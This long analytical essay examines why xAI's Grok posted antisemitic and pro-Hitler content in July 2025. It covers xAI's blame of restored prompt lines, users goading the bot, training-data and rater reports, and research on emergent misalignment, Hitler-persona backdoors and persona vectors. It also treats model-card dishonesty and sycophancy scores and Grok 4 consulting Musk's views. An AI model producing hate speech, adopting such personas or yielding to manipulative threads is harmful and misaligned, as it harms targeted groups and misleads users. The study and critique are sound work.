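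Other users wrote questions designed to get extreme answers. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, had posted approvingly about Grok's replies. In the comments, a user asked Grok which leader from the last century could best handle "this problem", meaning Jews. Grok named Hitler. When asked why he would be effective, it described the measures of the Holocaust with approval. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape fantasies, including one about a liberal commentator. Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after the version of Hitler in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. Willison records that Grok 4 repeated the name a few days later after finding it on the web.

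Nobody outside xAI has counted how many of the posts Grok wrote without being goaded, and xAI deleted many of them. The distinction still matters for finding the cause, because goading can explain why Grok produced a rape fantasy on request but not why it answered "Who is this lady?" as it did.

### xAI's technical account

xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025) begins with the normal procedure. Before connecting a new model to the @grok account, the company tests the model alone. It then tests the whole bot, with its special prompt and tools, against the range of personas found on X. xAI did not write whether the update of July 7 went through any of this. The update changed the surrounding software rather than the model, so a procedure designed for new models may have missed it.

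The update affected what xAI calls an "upstream code path", presumably the software that assembles the bot's input before the model receives it. Old code in that path became active and appended a set of out-of-date instructions to the input. xAI published the instructions, which consisted of six general lines about content and attitude and five about formatting. They stayed active for 16 hours, which fits the interval between 11 p.m. and the shutdown at 3:13 p.m. xAI named no employee and did not allege an unauthorized edit, although it had alleged one in May. It described the restored instructions as an unintended effect of an ordinary update.

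xAI then ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible. It blamed three of the eleven lines:

- The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and went on to forbid repeating information from the original post.

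xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. The company deleted the whole appended set, not just the three lines. It then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies to confirm that they no longer did.

This is the right kind of evidence, and only xAI could have gathered it, but the company reported its conclusion without the results. It did not say how many times it ran each version, how often extreme replies appeared with and without each line, or whether it removed the lines one at a time or together. Readers therefore can't tell whether the first line alone accounted for most of the effect or whether all three were needed. xAI also called the three lines the "main culprits", which implies that others contributed.

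xAI observed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8", so at least three hours passed before it switched the bot off. In May it had promised a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The delay and the earlier promise bear on whether the company is accountable for the posts, whichever sentence produced them.

### How the old lines could act on a hostile thread

Suppose a user posts an antisemitic joke, others reply in kind, and one of them tags @grok. A model under ordinary instructions would probably answer in its usual register or decline. Under the second blamed line, Grok should match the post's contemptuous tone. The first line removes a reason for holding back, because under it Grok need not mind offending the people most likely to object. Under the third, Grok should write an engaging, human reply without repeating what the post already contains. It therefore has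 to do more than agree, and in such a thread the easiest thing to add is a more extreme remark of the same kind.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and under a post about gardening they would produce a chatty remark about gardening. They may therefore have looked harmless to whoever wrote them, and testing them on ordinary posts would reveal little.

The mirroring explanation fits Torba's comment section well. It fits the first Steinberg reply less well, since the question there was neutral and the remark in the screenshot was sexist, not antisemitic. Two instructions that xAI did not blame may help explain that reply. One required Grok to mention any news or world event related to the post, which could explain why a question about a woman in a screenshot brought up the Texas floods. The other forbade links and citations, so readers could not see where Grok had found the name.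 Grok could have picked up the meme about surnames from a search result about the troll account that already had hostile replies attached. xAI wrote that the old code made Grok susceptible to "existing X user posts", which could include posts that Grok retrieved, but its detailed explanation mentions only posts in the same thread.

Grok also failed to follow some of the restored instructions. One required it to make clear when it was guessing, but it identified the woman without expressing doubt.

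### The published "politically incorrect" line

Before July 12, most reports traced the posts to the line xAI had published on July 6. The line was new and could plausibly have encouraged such posts, and xAI deleted it on the day of the scandal. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. Grok wrote on July 8 that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* sensibly warned that the model might only have generated a plausible answer.

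The published line is easy to confuse with the first line that xAI blamed. The published line let Grok make politically incorrect claims if it had evidence for them, whereas the restored line that xAI blamed told Grok not to fear offending people and required no evidence. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the faulty prompt as telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, but that describes the published line, which xAI's thread does not mention.

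The dates allow a rough comparison of the two.

| | Old instructions inactive | Old instructions active |
|---|---|---|
| Published line in the prompt | July 6 to 7: antisemitic claims about Hollywood, no reported praise of Hitler | July 8: praise of Hitler and the other extreme posts |
| Published line removed | After the shutdown: no reported outbreak | At most some hours on July 8: effect unknown |

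The published line was in the prompt without the old instructions for about 31 hours, from Sunday evening until the update on Monday night. If it had been enough to make Grok praise Hitler, somebody would probably have noticed on Monday. xAI also brought the line back. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that on July 15 the company restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, and it mentions no second outbreak after that. This is further evidence that the line was not enough on its own to cause the posts.

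It does not rule out the published line, which permitted politically incorrect claims, as a contributing cause. On July 8 that line and the old instructions were probably both in Grok's input for at least part of the day. The line may have little effect alone but much more when Grok is replying to a neo-Nazi thread and another instruction tells it to match the thread's tone. To find out, xAI would have had to test the old instructions without the published line (the lower right of the table). It may have run this test, but it did not report one.

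The comparison has other weaknesses. eWeek reports several updates to the prompts between Sunday and Tuesday, so the published line was not the only change. Users' behavior also changed, since few people knew on Monday that Grok could be provoked, but by Tuesday afternoon extremists were competing to provoke it. And xAI had released Grok 4 by July 15, so the restored line may have been given to a different model.

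In the days around the apology, The Decoder found a version of the permission in the updated prompts, now requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The Decoder also reported that xAI had removed such permissions from Grok 3, while Grok 4's prompt contained one. If xAI had concluded that the line was dangerous in itself, it would be strange to remove it from one version of Grok and apparently leave it in another. More likely, xAI deleted the line on July 8 as a precaution, before it knew the cause, and later decided that the line was safe or worth the risk.

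### Antisemitic replies before the update

Grok had made antisemitic claims before the old code became active, which is a harder problem for xAI's account. On July 6, it wrote that "Jewish executives" still dominated the leadership of major studios and that critics linked this to progressive themes some people saw as subversive. According to The Verge, this exchange took place before xAI published the new prompt. MobileSyrup (2025) quotes further posts about Hollywood dated July 7, with claims of "cultural subversion to weaken Western values".

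Users had led Grok to this answer. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes the exchange. One user hinted that films become unwatchable "once you know", and another asked what there was to know. Grok named anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity, and was then asked whether a particular group was running Hollywood and injecting these themes. That question was only mildly leading, and Grok had handled the subject differently in June, when it called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic in a post quoted by eWeek.

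These replies were far milder than praise for Hitler, and a few answers from each month can't establish a trend. But the Monday night update cannot have caused a post on Sunday. The improvement Musk announced on July 4 might have changed the model. Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated its GitHub repository by hand, so the published line might have been in use for hours or days before it appeared there. Grok might also have given the same answer in June to a question phrased the same way. xAI's thread covers only the 16 hours when the old instructions were active, so it does not explain the weekend posts.

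Programmers call code or text "deprecated" when it was once in use and they have since replaced it. At least one of these eleven lines, the one beginning "You are extremely skeptical", was in the prompt that xAI published in May. If Grok had run on all eleven at some earlier time, it presumably hadn't praised Hitler then, or somebody would have noticed, so something else must have been different in July. It could have been the model, the published line, the way the code combined old and new instructions, or the thousands of users who were trying to provoke the bot. xAI never said when the old instructions had last been in force, so outsiders can't investigate this further. But the word "deprecated" suggests that the three lines xAI blamed did not cause the posts on their own.

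### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". In the narrow sense, this means that the July 7 update changed the bot's software and left the model's weights alone. xAI was in a position to know this, and nothing in the public record contradicts it. It added that no other service using a Grok model was affected, which makes sense if the fault lay in code that only the reply bot used. On Wednesday morning The Forward asked Grok again which historical figure should deal with the problem, and this time Grok suggested Nelson Mandela. That is consistent with xAI's account, though one answer, given after the bot's shutdown and without a hostile thread, proves very little.

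xAI's ablations can't show that the model was not to blame, though many readers took the sentence to mean that. If the extreme replies stop when the tester removes three lines, they depended on those lines, but they may have depended on the model just as much. To find out, xAI would have had to give the same eleven lines and threads to other models, including its own earlier ones, and compare the results. If several well-trained models had also praised Hitler, the lines would be dangerous in almost any model. If only Grok had done so, a better-trained model would have prevented the episode even with the faulty code in place. The invented figures for models A and B earlier show how the same replies can require both the prompt and the model.

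The model itself probably mattered. The restored lines asked for an engaging reply in the tone of the post, not for antisemitism, and a model with firmer limits could have followed them without recommending genocide. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, made this argument in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. He would rely on post-training, or at least a separate hate-speech detector, to prevent hateful answers. If one line in the prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was the more likely explanation.

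Messing was speaking before xAI published its thread, and he was judging the "politically incorrect" line, not the eleven restored ones. He favored a training change as the trigger, which has since become less convincing because the old instructions explain the sudden onset well. His point about the missing safeguards remains as convincing, and it fits xAI's first statement on July 8, quoted by CBS News, in which the company promised to "update the model where training could be improved". By July 12 xAI was attributing the fault to code in its thread, yet on the same day Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025).

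xAI had some interest in the explanation it chose. An accident with old code can be fixed in an afternoon and reflects badly on nobody in particular. A defect in the model would have cast doubt on the company's main product in the week it launched Grok 4, and a defect in the published line would have implicated a policy that Musk had demanded in public. This is no reason to think that xAI invented the old code. The account is specific, and it places the fault inside the company. But it is a reason to notice that xAI published the findings that exonerate the model and the policy without the numbers behind them.

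### Musk's explanation and xAI's

On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, which carries the Associated Press report, notes that he was responding to comments about a user who had tried to get Grok to make controversial statements. He had a point about posts of that sort. In 2016, Twitter users had likewise taken less than a day to bait Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler.

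Musk and xAI both said that users influenced Grok too much, but they gave different reasons. Musk described a weakness in Grok and implied that users had exploited it, while xAI attributed the behavior to Grok's instructions. If xAI is right, Grok was "compliant" largely because the company had instructed it to match the tone of each post.

The remedies also differ, since a model that gives in to users too readily needs further training, while one with bad instructions needs new instructions. If manipulation is the problem, the users share the blame. Traces of this view appear even in xAI's thread, where the company said it had disabled the bot "due to increased abusive usage" and rebuilt the system to "prevent further abuse".

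Neither Musk's explanation nor xAI's accounts for all the posts. Messing told Engadget that Musk wasn't necessarily wrong, but that jailbreaking did not fully explain the pro-Nazi posts. The Steinberg reply is the clearest exception, since the person who asked who the woman was had not tried to manipulate Grok. xAI's explanation fits that reply better, as long as "existing X user posts" includes posts that Grok found by searching.

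Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that after Grok came back online, its reply to one user was that deprecated code had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". Like Grok's explanations in May, this adds nothing to what xAI had already announced.

### What outsiders could not rerun

To repeat xAI's ablations, an outsider would need the exact model that powered the bot on July 8 and the complete text it received, with the old and new instructions in their original order. They would also need the threads and search results Grok was given. xAI had all of these, but the public had only the eleven lines, part of the prompt and a collection of screenshots. xAI had deleted many of Grok's replies, and the account that Grok tagged as the woman's was gone.

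A researcher could run an approximate test of the eleven lines by giving them to an available Grok model through the API, adding an invented hostile thread, and counting extreme replies with and without each line. A sharp increase from the blamed lines would show that they can have this effect. It would prove little if they didn't raise the rate sharply, because the model or the surrounding prompt might differ from those of July 8. New York Times reporters later used a similar method for political questions, applying the prompts xAI had used on various dates through the API, according to The Decoder.

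The published prompts are not enough to explain the July 8 posts. On that day, the GitHub repository contained the "politically incorrect" line but none of the three lines that xAI later blamed. Willison searched the repository's history for one of them, the line about offending people who are politically correct, and did not find it. This does not contradict xAI's explanation, since instructions it had retired before May would never have reached the repository.

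The wording in xAI's thread is slightly unreliable. The company attributes part of the damage to an instruction it quotes as "follow the tone and context" of the user, but that phrase doesn't appear among the eleven lines it printed. One of those lines, about reflecting the tone of the post, has a similar meaning. A tester rerunning the prompt would still want the original file, because small changes in wording can alter a model's replies.

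## What Grok's training may have contributed

### Musk's complaint about the foundation model

On July 12, 2025, xAI said the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was independent of the language model. Musk seemed to contradict this the same day. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to stop Grok from being either a left-wing caricature or "mechahitler". He said hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, and he blamed "garbage" in the foundation model, which is the model that pre-training produces before the company turns it into an assistant.

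Both statements can be partly true, because xAI was explaining what changed on the night of July 7, while Musk was explaining why he couldn't write a prompt that kept Grok behaving as he wanted. A model that has learned from a lot of extremist text might not show it for months, until the restored instructions and a hostile thread bring it out. In that case, the code change did so much damage because of what the model had already learned.

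The statements may also concern different models. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, so the bot presumably ran on an older model on July 8, but Musk was probably adjusting Grok 4. He called Grok 4's foundation model V6 and promised that V7 would be much better because xAI was choosing its training data more carefully. V7 was still in training on July 14, according to LatestLY's *Grok Major Improvement Coming* (2025).

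Musk's remark is weak evidence about the July 8 posts. He didn't publish the prompts he had tried or the answers he got. Some of the "mechahitler" behavior he was fighting may have come from Grok 4's web searches rather than its training. Much of what he called "garbage" was also unlike the July 8 posts. On July 13 he complained of a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense on the internet and a "much smaller mountain" from the right.

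The programmer Ian Bicking made a better argument for the model's role. Willison had guessed that the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims caused the problem. Bicking thought it credulous to blame a prompt update. He argued that nobody could push other models into Nazism and rape fantasies with such a small edit. He hadn't tested this, and nobody outside xAI knew about the restored instructions then. But if he was right about other models, something in Grok's training was different.

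### The public record on Grok's data and raters

X posts are a documented source of Grok's training data. In July 2024, users discovered a setting, switched on by default, that let X use their posts to train Grok. X's help page had previously listed only people's interactions with Grok as training material, and MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) reports that X had changed the wording within the previous month to include posts. The share of Grok's training text that comes from X posts is unknown. A large share might have exposed Grok to more hostile material than its competitors, but that is an inference.

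Musk also posted that he planned to change Grok's training data. Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025) reports that on June 21 he promised to use a new model, Grok 3.5 or 4, to rewrite the corpus of human knowledge, and that xAI would then "retrain on that". When he asked users for "divisive facts" for this purpose, their suggestions included Holocaust denial.

The model that was supposed to rewrite the corpus came out on July 9, so a model trained on the rewritten corpus cannot have produced the posts of July 8. xAI could have used a few hundred of the suggested "facts" in post-training within days, but nobody has shown that it did. Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that changing the underlying data would be fairly expensive but that she wouldn't put it past the company to try.

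Only press reports describe what xAI told its human raters. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on internal training documents and interviews with current and former "tutors", xAI's name for the people who write and grade sample answers. It reported that xAI's documents instructed tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism among the subjects Grok should avoid unless the user raised them. Several workers thought the method favored right-wing views, and one said they seemed to be training a "MAGA version of ChatGPT".

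None of these reported instructions calls for bigotry, but they could have contributed to it indirectly. If raters marked answers down for objecting to prejudice, the model might have learned to object less in general, even where the raters would have wanted an objection. Checking this would require the graded answers.

xAI has released very little of this material. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on disclosure and based in xAI's case on material about Grok 3, gives the company zero on all 20 indicators concerning training data. Those include the instructions to human annotators and the mix of social media, news and other text. Later models did better, at least formally. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, notes that xAI's first summary under the European Union's AI Act, for a model of July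 2026, reports using all six categories of source in the official template. A form that says yes to everything doesn't reveal much about proportions.

xAI has fought a similar duty in the United States, where California requires AI companies to post a summary of their training data from January 2026. In its lawsuit, xAI called the datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed.

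### Extremist text in a comparable collection

Grok's training data isn't public, so the best available measurement of extremist content in training data comes from Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens that researchers built to train the OLMo family of models. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) drew a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma and had four language models classify each one as extremist or not. The study tried three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers.

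They then had another model, GPT-4o mini, recheck every document the classifiers had flagged. With the most cautious classifier, between 150 and 176 documents remained, depending on the definition. Mattheis, who specializes in extremist speech, read 30 of the remaining documents closely. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and two of the nine openly called for violence. Six more were hate speech without such a narrative. Most of the rest were news stories, angry partisan texts or posts whose context was unclear.

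About half of the flagged documents were therefore what the researchers were looking for, which gives roughly 100 in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from computer code, so it would contain about 2.5 million such documents. If the estimate is ten times too high, there would still be 250,000. Nikolaev and Mattheis regard their rate as a lower bound because they had no practical way to search the rejected documents for cases the classifiers missed. However, the hand-read sample is small, and only one person coded it.

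The result supports Musk's remark in one respect, since large web collections do contain a lot of this material, but it also makes the remark less useful as an explanation. Most of Dolma comes from standard sources such as Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the researchers think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have learned from the same documents. If so, ChatGPT and Claude were also trained on neo-Nazi writing, and they did not praise Hitler that July. A model may need this exposure to imitate a Nazi fluently. Explaining why Grok did so requires either an unusually large amount of such material in its training data, which only xAI could confirm, or something that happened later.

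### How a narrow lesson produces a broad persona

Any later training that contributed could have been quite small. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, about an effect they had found by accident. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied it with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. The examples had nothing to do with politics or violence.

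The researchers then asked the retrained model ordinary open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a set of eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The retrained model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The effect also appeared in open models, though less often than in GPT-4o, and was clearest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

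Training on secure code, one of two controls, had no such effect. The other control used the same insecure code, but the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class, and the effect did not appear there either. The difference therefore lay in what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to be the kind of character who would secretly sabotage a user, and that this character also held other opinions.

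The researchers also trained a model to go along with harmful requests, as a jailbroken chatbot does, and the comparison bears on Musk's claim that Grok was "too compliant". That model complied much more often than the insecure-code model, which refused more harmful requests but volunteered hostile views in answer to innocent questions. Compliance and a hostile persona are therefore separate conditions that produce different behavior. Grok's posts in Andrew Torba's comment section look like compliance, while its reply about "Cindy Steinberg", in which it brought up a Jewish surname unasked, looks more like a hostile persona.

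Later experiments made the effect stronger and easier to produce. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, June 2025) trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40 percent of their answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and even models with only half a billion weights showed the effect.

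In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from June 2025, Miles Wang and other OpenAI researchers decomposed GPT-4o's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept. One feature became much more active after the harmful training. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. When they raised its activity in a normal model, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they lowered it in a misaligned one, the answers improved. These experiments tested a suspected cause by changing it directly, much like removing a line from a prompt. The paper also reports that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

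The experiment closest to Grok's case appears in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), for which Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each was harmless and could apply to many people, such as one that gave the person's favorite music as Wagner. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 adopted the persona of Hitler and became misaligned on other subjects too. The researchers also tied the persona to a harmless-looking formatting instruction, so that the model behaved normally unless the instruction appeared.

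The experiment raises a concern about Musk's call for "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect and true. Every item on a list of such statements could pass a fact-check while the selection pointed to a particular sort of speaker. The experiment suggests that a model trained on the list may pick up that speaker's character along with the facts. It is not known whether xAI ever trained on such a list.

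### Evoking a persona without training

All of these effects came from changes to the weights, whereas xAI blamed text in Grok's input. Two other studies connect training and prompts. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, summer 2025) compared the internal activity of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, under opposite system prompts, such as one asking for an evil assistant and one asking for a helpful one. The average difference in activity gave a direction inside the model for each trait. A prompt that pushed the model along the "evil" direction made evil answers more likely, and harmful training shifted the model along the same direction. Prompts and training can therefore act on the same internal pattern.

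Nikita Afonin and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, October 2025) put narrow examples of bad answers into the prompt without changing the models' weights. With 64 examples, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers to other questions 2 to 17 percent of the time, and with 256 examples the rate reached 58 percent. The researchers read the reasoning behind the misaligned answers and found that the models often justified them by taking on a reckless or dangerous persona.

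A thread of neo-Nazi posts on X resembles such a prompt, especially when combined with an instruction to match its tone. On this reading, xAI's explanation and the persona research complement each other, because the restored lines instructed Grok to sound like the people in the thread, and it had already learned the character in pre-training. Once Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the name became part of the thread and would have made similar posts more likely.

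The resemblance has limits. Afonin's examples were answers attributed to an assistant, whereas the posts in a thread come from other people, and most models learn in post-training to distinguish the two. Few threads contain 64 hateful posts. And the Steinberg reply answered a neutral question, so its persona would have had to come from the instructions, search results or Grok's training.

### What would have to be true of Grok

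The idea that training caused the July posts quickly became popular. Cooper (2025), a journalist at The American Prospect, consulted several experts and argued that models become "woke" because companies train them to be kind and truthful. Cooper reasoned that training a model to be anti-woke would therefore activate the opposite associations all at once, including cruelty and Nazism, and based this on the insecure-code result.

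The conjecture is reasonable, but the article goes further than the experiments. It claims that fine-tuning cannot remove these groupings of good and evil, but the OpenAI researchers reversed the bad behavior with a few hundred examples. The article also treats "anti-woke" training as equivalent to training a model to do harm. In the insecure-code experiment, the assistant betrayed the user, and the effect disappeared when the assistant no longer did so. Examples in which an assistant states conservative opinions politely and honestly may well have no such effect.

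For emergent misalignment through training to explain July 8, several things would need to hold:

- xAI trained the model on material that implied a hostile or contemptuous speaker.
- It deployed the result before the posts began. The improvement that Musk announced on July 4 is a candidate.
- The persona was present before the old code returned, at least at a low rate, or else it stayed hidden until instructions of that kind appeared.
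- It went beyond Jews and Hitler.

The evidence on the third condition is mixed. Grok's claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood, made on the weekend before the update, could be early signs of such a persona. But there were no reports of praise for Hitler before the old instructions took effect, and xAI said no other service using a Grok model was affected. A persona trained into the weights should have appeared in those services too, unless only the bot's model had the new training or only the bot's instructions triggered it.

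The fourth condition would be the most informative to test. Models in the experiments gave hostile answers about many subjects, including medicine and the future of AI. The reported posts from July 8 contained Nazi rhetoric, sexual violence and insults to politicians, mostly in threads where people were asking for them. Nobody reported that Grok gave dangerous medical advice that day, but reporters weren't looking for it, and people tend to ask about Nazism when a chatbot is posting Nazi rhetoric.

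The research shows that a small cue can bring out an extremist character in a capable model, and in one experiment the character was Hitler. None of these findings comes from the model that powered @grok that day. xAI could have looked for a persona feature in that model and measured how each restored line changed the feature's activity, with and without the July 4 improvement, but it has published no such test. Prompting alone explains the timing better than a persona created by training does, but training remains a plausible reason for the severity of the posts.

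### What xAI measured

xAI's own tests are the other source on the tendencies of its models. It released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out the following week. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the release. It contains a revealing sentence about the models before Grok 4, which were willing to help with serious crimes and showed "susceptibility to hijacking via injected instructions". xAI was referring to attacks from outside. Still, by its own description, the generation that probably powered the bot on July 8 was easily led by text added to its input.

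xAI's model cards report results for political bias, sycophancy and dishonesty. To test for political bias, xAI asks each question in two mirrored forms, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. A second model compares the answers for differences in hedging, warmth and moral language, and scores each pair 0, 0.5 or 1. For sycophancy, xAI measures how the model's answers to factual questions change when a user suggests a wrong answer. For dishonesty, it uses a public test called MASK, which puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its statement with what it says without pressure.

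| Model | Political bias | Sycophancy | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | 0.79; 0.89 without reasoning | 0.10; 0.13 | 0.47; 0.63 |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | not given | 0.19; 0.23 | 0.49; 0.46 |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | not given | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026, changed tests) | 20.4% | 0.01% | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 (2026, same tests as 4.5) | not given | 0.04% | 1.90% |

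The bias figures for Grok 4 Fast are high. An average of 0.79 on this scale means at least 58 percent of the pairs got the worst score. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) nonetheless says the company's safeguards greatly reduce this bias. The score doesn't show which side a model favors, so one that favored the left would do as badly as one that favored the right. It also measures differences in tone between two answers, so a model could pass by being equally contemptuous of both sides.

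The jump from 0.36 to 0.79 may reflect a difference in system prompts rather than training. xAI measured Grok 4 with a system prompt that contained instructions against these tendencies, and described such instructions as its primary safeguard. The card says they "sharply" reduced political bias but gives no figure for the model without them. If Grok 4 Fast had weaker instructions, the prompt could account for much of the gap. The card's claim is hard to reconcile with Musk's complaint in July that the system prompt could not solve the problem, unless xAI's prompt had improved a great deal in five weeks or xAI and Musk were judging success differently.

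The Grok 4 Fast card also reports a small ablation with numbers, which xAI's July thread lacked. The deployed prompt had no explicit instruction to be honest. When xAI added a few sentences telling the model to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 0.47 to 0.21 with reasoning on, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 with reasoning off. The effect of a line in the prompt therefore depends on the configuration of the model that receives it.

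Newer tests also show that the choice of model affects how often harmful system prompts succeed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an automated audit in which the system prompt encouraged misuse while the model was working as an agent. Grok 4 cooperated in 16 percent of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20 percent and Grok 4.20 in 32 percent, twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI describes the rise as a side effect of better instruction-following. The audit concerned misuse rather than hate speech, and all three models are newer than the one that probably wrote the July 8 posts, but it provides the kind of comparison across models that was missing in July.

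Some of the large apparent improvement in the later rows of the table may be real, but Grok 4.5's figures cannot be compared with earlier ones because SpaceXAI changed the tests. It stopped counting lies told in obvious role-play in the honesty test, and it replaced the political test with one called epistemic bias. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* omits the bias test. Only three of the six models have a published figure for political bias, and those figures come from two different tests.

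None of the published tests puts a model in a hostile thread and measures what it writes about Jews, which is a larger gap in all these measurements for a question about antisemitism. The Grok 4 Fast card's list of the requests xAI wants its models to refuse includes violent crime, hacking, drugs and weapons, but not hateful speech. A model could therefore have done very well on these tests and still have written all the July 8 posts.

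### Audits for antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six AI systems in more than 25,000 conversations between August and October 2025 for its AI Index, published in January 2026. Testers asked the systems whether they agreed with hateful statements, asked for the evidence on both sides of a false claim, held longer conversations, and supplied documents and images with hateful content to summarize or explain. The league graded the answers on whether the system recognized the bias and argued against it.

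On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Grok did particularly badly with documents and images and in longer conversations. The worst posts of July 8 also came from threads in which users kept pressing Grok.

Critics of the league object to what it counts as antisemitism. The index has three categories: anti-Jewish claims, anti-Zionist claims and extremism. Many people, including some Jewish groups, deny that opposition to Zionism is a form of bias against Jews, and in 2024 Wikipedia's editors judged the league generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The index reports the categories separately, so readers who reject the anti-Zionist category can ignore it.

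When the league tested four models in March 2025, none of them Grok, Meta and Google complained that it had used versions meant for developers instead of their consumer products. The same difference matters for Grok, whose reply bot has its own prompt. A score also mixes several abilities, so a system that misses a hateful symbol in a picture loses points even though it may just be bad at reading pictures.

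The index is limited evidence about the July posts. The league began testing a month after the episode, when xAI had already removed the old instructions and replaced the model. Its testers also brought the hateful material themselves and checked whether Grok pushed back, whereas in the most troubling July reply Grok introduced the subject. Still, the low score suggests that Grok was worse than its competitors at resisting antisemitic claims even after xAI deleted the old code. That weakness could come from its training, its remaining instructions or both.

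## July and August 2025: Grok answers questions about itself

People outside xAI had only the finished text of Grok's July 8 posts to work from. With Grok 4, which xAI released the next day, they could also see some of how it reached an answer. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The app displayed those steps, along with the searches it ran and the pages it found. Within a day, users had noticed something odd in them.

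### Searches for Musk's views

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist who runs an AI company, asked Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Gizmodo reports that Howard's video showed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" while the model worked, and that Grok drew on 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk. If both reports describe the same run, about 25 of the web pages were about Musk too.

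Willison's *Grok* (2025), a blog post of July 11, describes asking the same question on a paid account and getting the same result on the first attempt. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions, that the question was controversial and that searching might help. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok's stated reason was that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and it answered "Israel".

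Willison also reproduces a screenshot from a user who asked the same question, in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead. It found no posts by its own account on the subject, searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a comparison table, despite the request for one word.

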